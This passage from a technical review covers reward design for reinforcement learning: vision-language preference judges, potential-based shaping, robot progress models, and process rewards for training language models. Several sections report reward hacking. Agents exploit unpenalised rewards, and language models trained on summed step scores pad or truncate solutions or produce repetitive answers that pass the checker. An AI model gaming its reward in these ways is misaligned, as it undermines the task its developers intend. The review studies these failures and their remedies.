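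These studies used different tasks and models, so their results are hard to compare. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of reward: embedding similarity, a number from 0 to 5, code, and preference labels. The agents received no reward from the environment, and the results are averages over ten training runs.

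| Domain | Tasks | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWob | Five hard tasks on web pages, such as ticking boxes | HTML text |
| Wordle | Guessing a hidden word from coloured hints | Text |
| NetHack | Achieving a high game score | Text |
| Meta-World | Opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole | Images |

Llama 3 judged the text and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, judged the images. Preference labels were the only method that produced a useful reward in all four domains. Asking the models for numbers worked almost as well in MiniWob, where episodes are short, but far worse in NetHack. Embeddings did worst overall.

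The comparison is fairer to some methods than to others. For text, the embeddings came from a small sentence encoder, while the preference labels came from Llama 3. The code-writing method did not include a search like Eureka's, so its results apply only to reward programs written without feedback from training.

Code also depended heavily on what the language model knew about the environment. In a separate test on Meta-World, Klissarov and colleagues varied this information:

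| Reward | Information supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o, from images | None | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o, from images | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code by GPT-4o, from robot and object variables | None | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o, from robot and object variables | Background knowledge of available functions | 76% |
| Code by Llama 3, from robot and object variables | Background knowledge of available functions | 10% |
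| Preference labels by PaliGemma, from images | None | 72% |

Reward code performed as well as preference labels when the model writing it was strong and had good information. Preference labels worked without either condition, so they are more useful where no simulator supplies clean variables.

### Why comparisons help

In a small grid world with a key, a door and a goal, the reward fitted to preference labels peaked when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door, although nobody had listed these events as subgoals. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal. The peaks reduce the number of time steps over which the learning algorithm has to assign credit.

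Klissarov and colleagues also found that the learned rewards correlated more strongly with agents' value functions as the agents improved during training. In Wordle, the reward correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal policy. Since the optimal value function is the ideal potential, this is a reason to expect such scores to work well in a potential too.

A language model can judge progress in a task even if it can't choose good actions or predict their effects. MiniWob was the only environment where GPT-4o, choosing the actions itself, matched the agents trained on preference labels. Language models also did poorly when asked to pick the true next observation from a pair in which the other was random. Direct predictions of the next observation were correct 65% of the time in MiniWob, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A model that compares two observations doesn't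 need to know what the actions do, because the reinforcement learning algorithm learns that.

The method depends on the judge interpreting images accurately. PaliGemma's labels led to only 15% success at sweeping the cube into the hole. The success rate rose considerably after further training on about 100 images of the task captioned by GPT-4o. With that extra training, preference rewards averaged 89.9 across the domains, compared with 86.3 for the environments' human-designed rewards. Klissarov and colleagues present the two as equal in performance and say that an expert could always write more knowledge into a reward.

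To encourage exploration in NetHack, the standard method divides the reward for an observation by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the episode, so a second appearance earns an eighth as much as the first. The researchers replaced this rule with a prompt that showed the model two short sequences and discouraged repetition. The prompt worked as well as the rule, but only if they collected new labels during training and let the reward depend on recent history. Performance collapsed when they used only labels from old recordings. It was equally poor when the reward depended on a single observation, which cannot show whether the agent is repeating itself.

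### VLM-PBRS: putting the labels inside a potential

All the preference rewards above can change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use the fitted score as a potential instead, and keep the task reward. Their method, VLM-PBRS, works as follows:

1. The agent explores without shaping for 10,000 steps while the software stores camera images.
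2. Every 4,000 steps, the software picks 20 random pairs of images and sends them to a vision-language model with a short description of the goal. One prompt asks for the common elements, the relevant differences and a label.
3. A network learns a score r(s) for each image from the labels, with the Bradley–Terry model.
4. The software converts scores into potentials and recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored moves.
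5. The agent continues training on the task reward plus the shaping reward.

The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)), or 0 if s is a terminal state

where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the scores are −1 for a closed drawer, 0 for a half-open one and 2 for an open one. The potentials are then 0.24, 0.45 and 0.79. At γ = 0.99, opening the drawer halfway earns 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.24 = 0.20, and pushing it shut again costs about 0.21.

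The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the goal reward of 1, so the agent never receives a penalty for finishing a task that ends at the goal.

Both terms of each recomputed reward use the latest potential, so the cancellation behind the invariance theorem still holds. However, the agent's value estimates reflect older versions of the potential for a while, and Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that the changing rewards may slow convergence.

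The judges were deliberately small. Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, judged four Meta-World tasks, and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, judged three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. Each model runs on a single graphics processor. A training run of a million steps needs about 5,000 labels. Requesting 5 labels at a time gave the worst results, while batches of 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results to one another.

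### What the small judges got right

To measure the accuracy of the labels, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from expert attempts and asked about every pair in both orders, which makes 10,000 comparisons. A judge that always picked the same position would be right 49.5% of the time. The accuracy figures leave out answers of "no difference":

| Task | Label accuracy | Second image chosen |
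|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | 81% |
| Open a window | 54.7% | 94% |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | 93% |
| Open a door | 48.5% | 89% |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | 40% |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | 41% |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | 56% |

Ovis2, the judge in the first four rows, nearly always chose the second image. Every pair appears in both orders, so always choosing the second image would give one right and one wrong answer per pair. Any accuracy above or below 49.5% must therefore come from the cases where Ovis2 chose the first image. It did so 639 times for the window and 567 times for the drawer. We can infer from the figures that roughly nine in ten of these choices were correct for the window, but only about a third for the drawer. A judge with accuracy near 50% can therefore still produce a few informative or misleading labels.

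The order of the images is random during training, so the tendency to choose the second one favors either image at random and pushes their scores together. The potential then learns mostly from the rarer choices of the first image.

The experiment compared four rewards in five runs each: the sparse task reward, a human-designed dense reward, VLM-PBRS, and the sparse reward plus an RL-VLM-F reward. Each agent's score was its discounted return on the sparse reward. Once the object is in place, that reward is 1 per step until time runs out, so the return also measures how fast the agent finishes.

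Agents trained with VLM-PBRS learned faster than those trained with the sparse reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance. Sparse-reward runs that happened to reach the goal quickly learned the best policy afterwards, but many never reached it. Progress in the kitchen was slower and less reliable than in Meta-World. On the button task, VLM-PBRS outperformed the human-designed reward, which is not potential-based and can lead to an inferior policy. On the other tasks, a good dense reward should do better, because it uses exact positions and is available from the first step.

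The RL-VLM-F reward did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks. This comparison tests the form of the reward more than the original RL-VLM-F method, because both versions used the same small judges and a single prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues used larger models and two prompts. With equally unreliable labels, the potential did less harm than the direct reward.

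### Inconsistent and systematic errors

Some wrong labels cancel out before they reach the agent. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, asked language models to rank consecutive states from text descriptions, sometimes several times per pair. They fitted a score σ with the Bradley–Terry model and rewarded the agent for the change in score:

r = σ(current state) − σ(previous state)

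Suppose the judge prefers state b to state a in a share p of its answers. The fit is best when the predicted probability equals p, which gives

σ(b) − σ(a) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

At p = 0.9 the difference is 2.2, at 0.6 it is 0.4 and at 0.5 it is zero. Lin and colleagues prove that as the answers approach an even split, the two scores converge and the reward for moving between the states disappears. The agent then learns nothing from the pair, but it isn't misled either. This result depends on rewarding the difference between scores. If the agent received the score itself, it would earn 3 per step for going back and forth between two states that both had a score of 3.

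Fitting one network to many labels also averages out some errors. In a grid world with one locked door, the trained scores ranked pairs of states more accurately than the labels did for three of the four judges, though the gain for the weakest was only one percentage point:

| Judge | Labels correct | Trained scores correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 54% | 55% |
| Mixtral | 65% | 74% |
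| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 98% |

With one query per pair, agents that relied on the two weakest judges failed to learn this task. Using five queries per pair sped up learning with Mixtral in all four environments tested. In a simulated test with two locked doors, agents became nearly optimal with ten queries per pair, using labels that were only 60% accurate.

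Errors in that simulation were independent, so the majority of ten answers is right 63% of the time, wrong 17%, and tied otherwise. But a judge that always repeats its answer and is wrong on 40% of the pairs is still wrong on those pairs after ten queries. For them, p is close to 1 for the wrong state, so the formula gives a large misleading reward. Consistency measures the judge's confidence, and the theorem does not protect against confident errors.

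Systematic errors of this kind occurred with a simulated one-legged hopper. The hopper should move forward without falling, so Lin and colleagues' prompt asked the judges to compare speeds. Rewards from the weaker models then encouraged the hopper to go ever faster. In that case, using the score directly worked better than using differences.

Even a rule written by a person can be consistently wrong. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) extended the method to teams of agents. In one team, an agent clears rubble so that another can reach victims. A hand-written rule always ranked clearing rubble that blocked a passage first, although it would sometimes have been quicker to clear harmless rubble on the way than to come back for it later. The team learned slightly more slowly with this rule than with GPT-4o's rankings.

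The remedy depends on the source of the error. If a model favours whichever image comes second, querying it with both orders produces an even split, which the fit then ignores. Reordering doesn't correct errors about the task, which require giving the model better information. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the language model's preferences correlated very poorly with the true values. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation.

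The form of the reward determines how much harm the remaining errors can do. Lin and colleagues leave out the discount factor and the task reward, so the invariance theorem does not apply. Their agents exploited the reward unless the researchers added a penalty per step or discounted the rewards. If every label were reversed, the agent would learn to move away from the goal, with no other reward to correct it.

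Müller and Kudenko tested how wrong labels affect VLM-PBRS on the door task. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the true ranking and reversed a chosen share of its labels, then trained 20 agents at each error rate. Learning improved clearly once 60% of the labels were correct. When fewer than 50% were correct, agents tended to start out worse than those with only the sparse reward. But even agents trained with every label wrong eventually learned the task and did better than the sparse-reward agents.

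Müller and Kudenko suggest that even wrong shaping may make exploration more efficient. One possible reason is that, by Wiewiora's equivalence, positive potentials act like high initial value estimates, which encourage an agent to try more actions. The experiment covers a single task in which the agent could still find the goal by exploring. On a longer task, a reversed potential could keep the agent away from the goal throughout training, even though the best policy remained the same.

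## Progress models trained for robots

VLM-PBRS used general-purpose vision-language models as judges, and on some tasks their labels were no better than chance. A progress model is trained, usually on thousands of robot recordings, specifically to estimate how far a task has advanced. Such models are most needed outside simulation, where a robot has only its joint readings and camera images unless it is given extra sensors or software that estimates positions.

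### Why one picture is not enough

Suppose a robot has to put three blocks into a box, and its only camera is on its wrist. Gripping the first block looks almost the same as gripping the third. If picking up and placing each count as one step, the true progress at the three grips is 1/6, 3/6 and 5/6. A model given only the current image cannot distinguish the grips, so it minimizes squared error by predicting the average, 0.5, for all three.

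*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a July 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, describes progress as a hidden state that depends on history, so a single image may not reveal it. Showing the model a sequence of images can help. A short window of recent frames is available during the task, but it leaves out anything that happened earlier, such as the robot putting a block in a box. A complete video includes those earlier steps, but is available only after the attempt ends. The progress an image shows also depends on the instruction. A closed drawer means success if the robot was told to close it, but no progress if it was told to open it.

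### Scores, changes and rankings

These models most often output a progress score P, for example from 0 to 1. Using P itself as the reward at every step would give the robot a reason to linger in high-scoring states, like the agent beside the open door. Rewarding the change in P, P(next) − P(current), removes most of that incentive. Multiplying P(next) by the discount factor and setting P to zero at the end of the episode turns this reward into potential-based shaping.

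Other models compare two moments and directly predict the signed change in progress between them. That prediction can serve as a reward as is, but total progress is then a sum of many predictions, so their errors add up. If a model compares frames once a second during a five-minute task and overestimates each change by 0.001, the total is 0.3 too high by the end.

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses signed changes in their coarsest form. Annotators mark each short interval as progressing (+1), regressing (−1) or stagnant (0), and the model learns to predict these labels from recent images and the robot's joint readings. Adding up the predictions gives a progress curve. A second output detects when the task is finished and sets the curve to 1 at that point, which limits drift. One annotator could label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift this way, compared with 100 when marking where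 each subtask began and ended.

A third group of models ranks images, clips or whole attempts. Fitting a score to these rankings turns them into rewards, as it does with preference labels. This works only if one score can represent all the comparisons, which is impossible if a judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

### Labels from the clock

People can score frames for progress directly, but this is slow and subjective. They can instead mark a few key moments and let software fill in the values between them. Simulator variables and large vision-language models can also supply labels. Timestamps are the easiest source. In a successful demonstration of length T, the frame at time t gets the label t/T, on the assumption that later frames are closer to the goal.

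With clock labels, a robot can earn reward while making no progress, as a recording described by Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Grana* shows. A robot assembling a model aeroplane takes 37.2 seconds to insert a screw. After 8.3 seconds it drops the screw, but it still fetches a drill, brings it to the empty hole and puts it back. It then reaches for the screw again, and recovery starts at 27.3 seconds. The clock label for this subtask is 0.22 when the screw slips and 0.73 when recovery starts. If the reward is the change in the label, the robot receives about half of the subtask's total reward during the 19 seconds without a screw, the same as if it had stood still, and no penalty for losing the screw.

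A trained model can be less crude than its time-based labels because it receives images but not the elapsed time. It learns roughly how late in a demonstration a given kind of image tends to appear. This average can be a good guide to progress if most demonstrations run smoothly, but it becomes less reliable as pauses and retries increase. Collections of successful demonstrations also contain few failures, so the model has little opportunity to learn when to give a low score late in an attempt. Some developers create examples of failure by playing recordings backwards, cutting them short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. The survey warns that physically implausible failures can leave artefacts that a policy could exploit.

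### Giving each subtask a share

ProcVLM, from May 2026, replaces the clock with the structure of the task. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, had a large vision-language model divide about 400,000 recordings into subtasks. Each subtask gets a weight

w = K × (subtask duration) ÷ T, limited to between 0.75 and 1.25

where K is the number of subtasks. Its share of the progress is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Suppose four subtasks take 10, 20, 20 and 50 seconds. Their unlimited weights are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 2, which become 0.75, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.25. The shares are then 21%, 22%, 22% and 35%, whereas the clock would give 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%.

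Within a subtask, the labels rise in proportion to how much the image changes from frame to frame, so a pause adds almost nothing. But visual change is never negative, so the labels cannot fall even when work is undone. In the screw example, the detour with the drill changes the image a lot and would count as progress, perhaps more than carefully aligning the screw.

The trained model partly makes up for this by describing the current stage and the remaining actions before it gives a score. Feng and colleagues measured how well it detected success in recordings of a real robot's successes and failures, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.67 without examples of the tasks and 0.79 after one successful demonstration of each. Robometer, a progress model trained on more than a million recordings, scored about 0.45 in both cases.

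### Finding the unfinished subtask

Grana handles setbacks explicitly. The user supplies an ordered list of K subtasks in plain language. The model first selects the one that is still unfinished, numbered from k = 0, and then estimates its local progress p between 0 and 1. Total progress is

P = (k + p) ÷ K

With six of nine subtasks complete and the seventh half done, P is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the screw falls, p drops to 0 and P drops to 6/9, or 0.67, so the robot loses credit for the screw but keeps credit for the wing it has already attached.

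To make the training labels, people mark where subtasks end and where the robot works poorly or loses progress, and software turns these marks into a progress curve. Within an attempt, the curve rises 20 times as fast during normal work as during poor work, and a dropped part resets local progress to zero. In the recording above, the local label reaches 0.88 just before the screw slips, stays at 0 during the detour and climbs to 1 once the robot recovers the screw. Annotating a minute of video took 1.5 minutes on average, compared with 2.6 when people assigned numerical scores. Reviewers accepted 90% of the annotations without revision, compared with 76% for numerical scores.

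Choosing the wrong subtask could distort the total badly, so Cao and colleagues also train the model on its own wrong choices. A subtask that is already complete should get p = 1, and one that the robot has not reached should get p = 0. If the seventh subtask is half done and the model selects the eighth, the correct p is 0 and the total is 7/9 instead of 6.5/9. Choosing a neighbouring subtask therefore changes the total by at most 1/9, provided p is correct. The formula assumes that completed subtasks stay complete. If the wing fell off while the robot was inserting the screw, P would still count the wing as attached unless the model selected the wing subtask again.

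To test the labels separately from the model, the researchers trained Robometer once on its original targets and once on their own. They checked how often its score dropped after an annotated failure and rose again on recovery. With the new targets, this happened for 85% of failures with a model car, up from 49%, and 70% with the aeroplane, up from 60%. A score that only increases with time would get 0% on this test, though random scores can do well. The retrained model also ranked good execution above poor execution more often, which random scores would not do.

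Dividing the task into subtasks also helped GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model. Its typical error was 1.6 subtasks out of ten when it estimated total progress on the car task directly, and 0.5 when it first selected the subtask and then estimated progress within it. Each two-step estimate took 42 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for Grana, which has only 4 billion parameters. Grana's error was 0.39 subtasks after training on 15 labelled recordings of the car task.

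### RoboReward and the accuracy of general-purpose models

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) presented the first large comparison of vision-language models as judges of real robots. Its benchmark contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. A model scores each whole episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete), and people checked every reference score. The score is a single reward at the end of an attempt, but it gives partial credit for failures. In simulated tests, policies trained faster with learned scores of this kind than with a learned success-or-failure signal.

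Their measure is the average distance between the predicted and the true score. These are some of the 22 models:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 |

A judge that always answered 3 would never be wrong by more than 2, so an error of 1.61 is very poor. Errors also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.37 on one dataset and 1.49 on another, and the best model overall had an error of 1.39 on a two-arm task. Newer general-purpose models have replaced those in the table, and GPT-6's improvement on the car task suggests that results depend on the form of the question as well as the model.

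Lee and colleagues fine-tuned RoboReward 8B, an open model, on 45,072 examples. Most available recordings show successes, so they made failure examples from these recordings by cutting them short or pairing them with different instructions. For example, they paired a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. A language model proposed the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejected examples whose scores did not fit. Leaving out all of these failure examples raised the error of the smaller 4-billion-parameter version from 0.85 to 1.45.

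The researchers then asked whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy. They took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training and used each to fine-tune policies on three simulated tasks. Accuracy on separate recordings correlated strongly with the success of the resulting policies (r = 0.83). On a real robot arm, they started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations and ran 20 test trials per task:

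| Source of reward | Place a toy on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |

The ranking matches the benchmark, although two models and two short tasks are a thin basis for a general rule.

### Choosing which recorded actions to imitate

Many robot projects use progress models on recordings, where rewards don't have to be computed in real time. In weighted imitation, the policy learns to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those followed by progress. Cao and colleagues gave each action a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on the change in Grana's score. Weighting can pick out the useful parts of a recording even when every recording ends in success.

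Grana was tested on assembling the aeroplane and the car, which takes three to five minutes, with 12 trials for each policy. The starting policies succeeded 25% of the time. After training on 20 demonstrations and 12 further recordings, plain imitation reached 42% on both tasks and imitation weighted by Grana reached 58%. Weighting by SARM2, another model that tracks subtasks, gave 33% and 42%. In a second round, where all 12 new recordings were successes, the aeroplane result was 50% without Grana's weights and 75% with them, and the car result was 42% without them and 67% with them. Each of these gaps is only two or three trials. The four comparisons are more convincing together, with 31 successes in 48 trials using the weights and 21 in 48 without them.

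Mao and colleagues report a larger effect on folding a towel, an eight-stage task with a 120-second limit. Plain imitation of 972 recordings succeeded 62.1% of the time. Weighting the recordings by SARM (the predecessor of SARM2) raised success to 78.5%, and their full method raised it to 99.4%. Combining SARM's weighting rule with ARM's progress estimates gave 92.3%, so about two thirds of the gain over SARM came from the estimates and the rest from a better weighting rule.

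The choice of scorer can also do harm. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on clock labels from 24 collections of videos. For four short tasks on real robots, they collected 60 attempts by an existing policy and used the scores to decide which attempts, or parts of attempts, it should imitate. Each figure below comes from 60 test trials:

| Task | Starting policy | Scores from unmodified Qwen3-VL | Scores from the fine-tuned model |
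|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from its box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The policy also trained on new data, so the last column doesn't measure the value of the scores alone. But both scorers used the same 60 attempts, and on the drawer one cut the success rate by more than half while the other raised it. The fine-tuned model's success also shows that clock labels, despite their flaw, can be good enough for short tasks.

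### Rewards during practice

Online training, in which the policy keeps acting and collecting rewards, has produced smaller gains. Wu and colleagues used their model's score as the only reward for PPO on simulated tasks from ManiSkill3. Over about 768,000 steps, success rose from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for a reward computed from the simulator's variables. Success reached 57.4% with Robometer's scores and fell to 53.4% with RoboReward 8B's. These differences are close to the spread between repeated evaluations, and the team trained only one policy per reward.

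Starting from an untrained policy is much harder. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained such policies with PPO on 75 simulated tasks, with three training runs per task and 50 test episodes per run. Average success rates ranged from 4.4% to 11.8% when the rewards came from one of five visual progress models, compared with 8.8% when the policy was rewarded only for success.

Their own method requires a simpler judgment from the vision-language model. GPT-5.5 first divides the task into two to seven steps and writes a small reward program for each. Only the current step's program is active. When the step appears to be complete, Qwen3.5-9B uses the images to label it a success, a failure or unknown. A success label earns the policy a one-time bonus and activates the next program. The policy also receives the number of the current step, much as an agent with a reward machine receives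 the machine's state. This method succeeded 49.0% of the time.

The comparison favours RoboStep because its reward programs, and the rule that decides when to query the vision-language model, read the simulator's variables, whereas the progress models had only images. Average success was even higher, at 58.8%, when a rule replaced the visual check, so much of the advantage comes from the step-by-step programs. The visual check did beat the rules on cloth, rope and water, where completion is hard to define by positions.

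### Accurate on recordings, safe to optimise

A model can track progress accurately on recorded attempts and still be a poor reward. Its accuracy is averaged over the images in a test set, but training a policy shifts the images toward ones the model scores highly, including ones it scores too high by mistake. A safe reward has to stay accurate, or at least not too high, in the states the policy reaches as a result.

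Some evidence suggests that reward-model accuracy and policy success are correlated. There was such a correlation in the RoboReward experiments, and Cao and colleagues found that across four reward models, lower error on 50 unfamiliar tasks went with equal or higher policy success on two other tasks. But those policies learned from fixed recordings, so they could not discover the reward model's mistakes by trying new actions. The real-robot training with RoboReward was online but lasted only 6,000 steps, or about 86 attempts of the maximum length.

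Wu and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing their model's scores with the simulator's signals before and after training. Agreement should have fallen if the policy had learned to exploit the scores, but the share of pairs of moments that the model ranked correctly rose from 80% to 93%. This is reassuring for a short run that began with a competent policy, though the rise may be partly because successful attempts are easier to judge.

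Other results show that a reward model can be accurate on a benchmark and still fail to help train a policy. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of 22 models on its own benchmark, but it did not improve the policy in the ManiSkill3 test. On RoboStep's 75 tasks, policies trained with it averaged 8.1%, lower than those trained with a reward for success alone. RoboReward 8B had learned to judge finished episodes, whereas these tests used it to reward a policy during an episode.

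In tests by Zhang and colleagues, wrongly accepting incomplete steps did more harm than wrongly rejecting completed ones. They replaced their visual check with one that made errors at a chosen rate. With no errors, policies succeeded 94.0% of the time on a set of Meta-World tasks. Success fell to 66.0% when the check rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when it accepted 30% of incomplete steps. After a wrong rejection the robot can try again, but a false positive gives it the bonus and moves it on to a step it is not ready for.

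Checking more often whether a step is finished can make a reward worse. In a version of RoboStep that queried the model at fixed intervals, success on Meta-World was 31.4% with a query every 128 steps and 12.7% with one every 16. If each query had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting an unfinished step, at least one of eight queries would do so 34% of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a verifier that has a low rate of false acceptances on images from the policy being trained, even if another verifier is more accurate overall.

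## Step rewards for training language models on long tasks

In the methods described so far, language models supply plans, reward code or judgements for another learner, but a language model can also be the learner. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models that reason for thousands of words about a math problem or call a search engine dozens of times, and they often reward only a correct final answer.

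*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model with reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to that text. The reward is typically zero until the last token, and the discount factor is commonly 1. For an agent with tools, the state also includes what the tools return, and each turn consists of some reasoning, a tool call and its result.

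### One score for a whole attempt

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO compares each outcome with a value function, which for a language model usually means a second large network. GRPO does without one. It samples several attempts at the same prompt and compares their rewards, using this formula from *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

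Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and Aᵢ is the advantage of every token in that attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of a successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token of a failed one gets −0.58. In a failed attempt, a search agent may have found the right document on its third turn and misread it on its fortieth, but both turns get the same penalty. In a successful attempt, pointless page visits get the same credit as the decisive one.

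*VeriGate* (2026) also points out that if all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

### Where step scores come from

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's work, such as each line of a calculation. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues produced the first large set of labels for training such models, PRM800K, by having human annotators judge each step of written solutions to mathematical problems.

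Human labels are expensive, so other researchers soon turned to sampling. They keep the solution up to a given step, have a model complete it several times, and label the step with the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the label is 0.75. This requires only the final answers, but a lot of computation. According to Yang and colleagues, later work found that sampled labels are often worse than human ones. For example, a mistaken step can get a high label because the model later corrects the mistake and still reaches the right answer.

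Human labels also differ from sampled ones in that a person judges whether a step is correct, whereas sampling estimates the chance of success from that point. Restating the question, for example, is correct but doesn't improve that chance. In 2024 Setlur and colleagues defined the reward for a step as the change in the chance of success, which makes it a potential difference. A step that raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.75 gets a reward of 0.5, and restating the question afterwards gets 0.

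Process reward models proved useful for choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick one of 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH benchmark. Its choices were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

During training, the step scores serve as rewards. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version of GRPO in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Training on the scores proved harder than using them to select answers. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model listed process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt. Cheng and colleagues cite that report when they name reward hacking as a key obstacle.

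### Summed scores and minimum scores

Cheng and colleagues blame the hacking mainly on adding up the step scores. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.6, and another has three that each score 0.9. The sums are 6 and 2.7, so training favours the longer solution even though each of its steps is more doubtful. If the scores were independent probabilities that a step is correct, the longer solution would have a 0.6% chance of being entirely correct and the shorter one a 73% chance. A model can also raise its sum by adding unnecessary steps that score above zero.

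The minimum scores, 0.6 and 0.9, rank the two solutions the other way round. Researchers already used the minimum to choose among finished answers, and Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, applies it to training. Each step receives the lowest score from that point onwards, and steps after the worst one receive zero. For a solution with an error in its third step, the two rules give:

| Step | Score | Sum of remaining scores | PURE |
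|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

When the step scores are added up, even the wrong step has a positive value, because a high score follows it. PURE gives the model no credit for step 4, which builds on the error.

The change takes little code. Before training on the scores, the software multiplies each score r by the weight

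e^(−r/T) ÷ Σ e^(−rⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all steps of the solution. When T is small, almost all the weight goes to the lowest score, so an ordinary sum of the weighted scores comes close to the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues tested PURE on three base models. Training collapsed at the start when they summed the step scores. When they used the minimum score instead, step scores alone gave results comparable to rewarding correct final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. The best model also received a 10% share of final-answer rewards and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

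In one of their examples of the collapse, the first three steps of a solution planned the work and scored well, while some of the six steps that carried it out were wrong. Summing the scores made planning more likely and the incorrect steps less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem, rather than simply to pad its solutions.

Taking the minimum creates the opposite incentive, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues also observed hacking through answers with only one step or none. PURE adjusts the baseline for each token to prevent the one-step answers. Training also collapsed within five updates because of long, repetitive answers that the final-answer checker accepted as correct.

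### Rewarding the known points of a solution

Progressive point matching bases step rewards on a known solution, whereas a process reward model may have to judge a step without one. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, September 2026), a language model turns a reference solution into a rubric, a short list of statements, called reasoning points, that another solution either satisfies or doesn't. The software splits each attempt into segments, and a second language model judges how many points the attempt has reached by the end of each one. The reward for a segment is the increase in that number.

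One of their problems is to find how many adult animals live in Beverly Forest. Its rubric has four points: Pine Ridge has 4 eagles, Beverly Forest has 8 eagles, Beverly Forest has 8 adult animals in total, and the final answer is 8. If an attempt reaches the first point in its first segment, the second in its second, none in its third and the last two in its fourth, the segments earn 1, 1, 0 and 2. An attempt that stops after the second point still earns a total of 2 from the rubric, although its final-answer reward is zero.

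A correct solution that takes another route might miss some of these points. Fu and colleagues therefore count a point as reached once the attempt has reached every later point that depends on it. In theory, an attempt with a correct final answer then gets credit for every point, however the model found the answer.

The rewards in an attempt sum to the number of points reached at the end. Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy can always reach the goal, the best policies are the same as with the final-answer reward alone. The condition matters because failed attempts keep their partial credit, whereas potential-based shaping would subtract it at the end. Suppose the best available approach reaches all ten points and succeeds half the time, and otherwise reaches none, while a cautious approach always reaches eight and never finishes. The average total rewards are 5 and 8, so training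 favours the approach that never succeeds. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a similar effect when the token limit is too low for the model to finish the task.

Fu and colleagues' mathematics experiments also depart from the theory. They prompt a language model to work out which points depend on which, and instruct it not to let a final answer make specific derivations redundant. A correct answer reached by an unusual route can therefore receive less than full credit. In most experiments, they add the ordinary final-answer reward, which reduces this problem.

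### Why partial credit scales better

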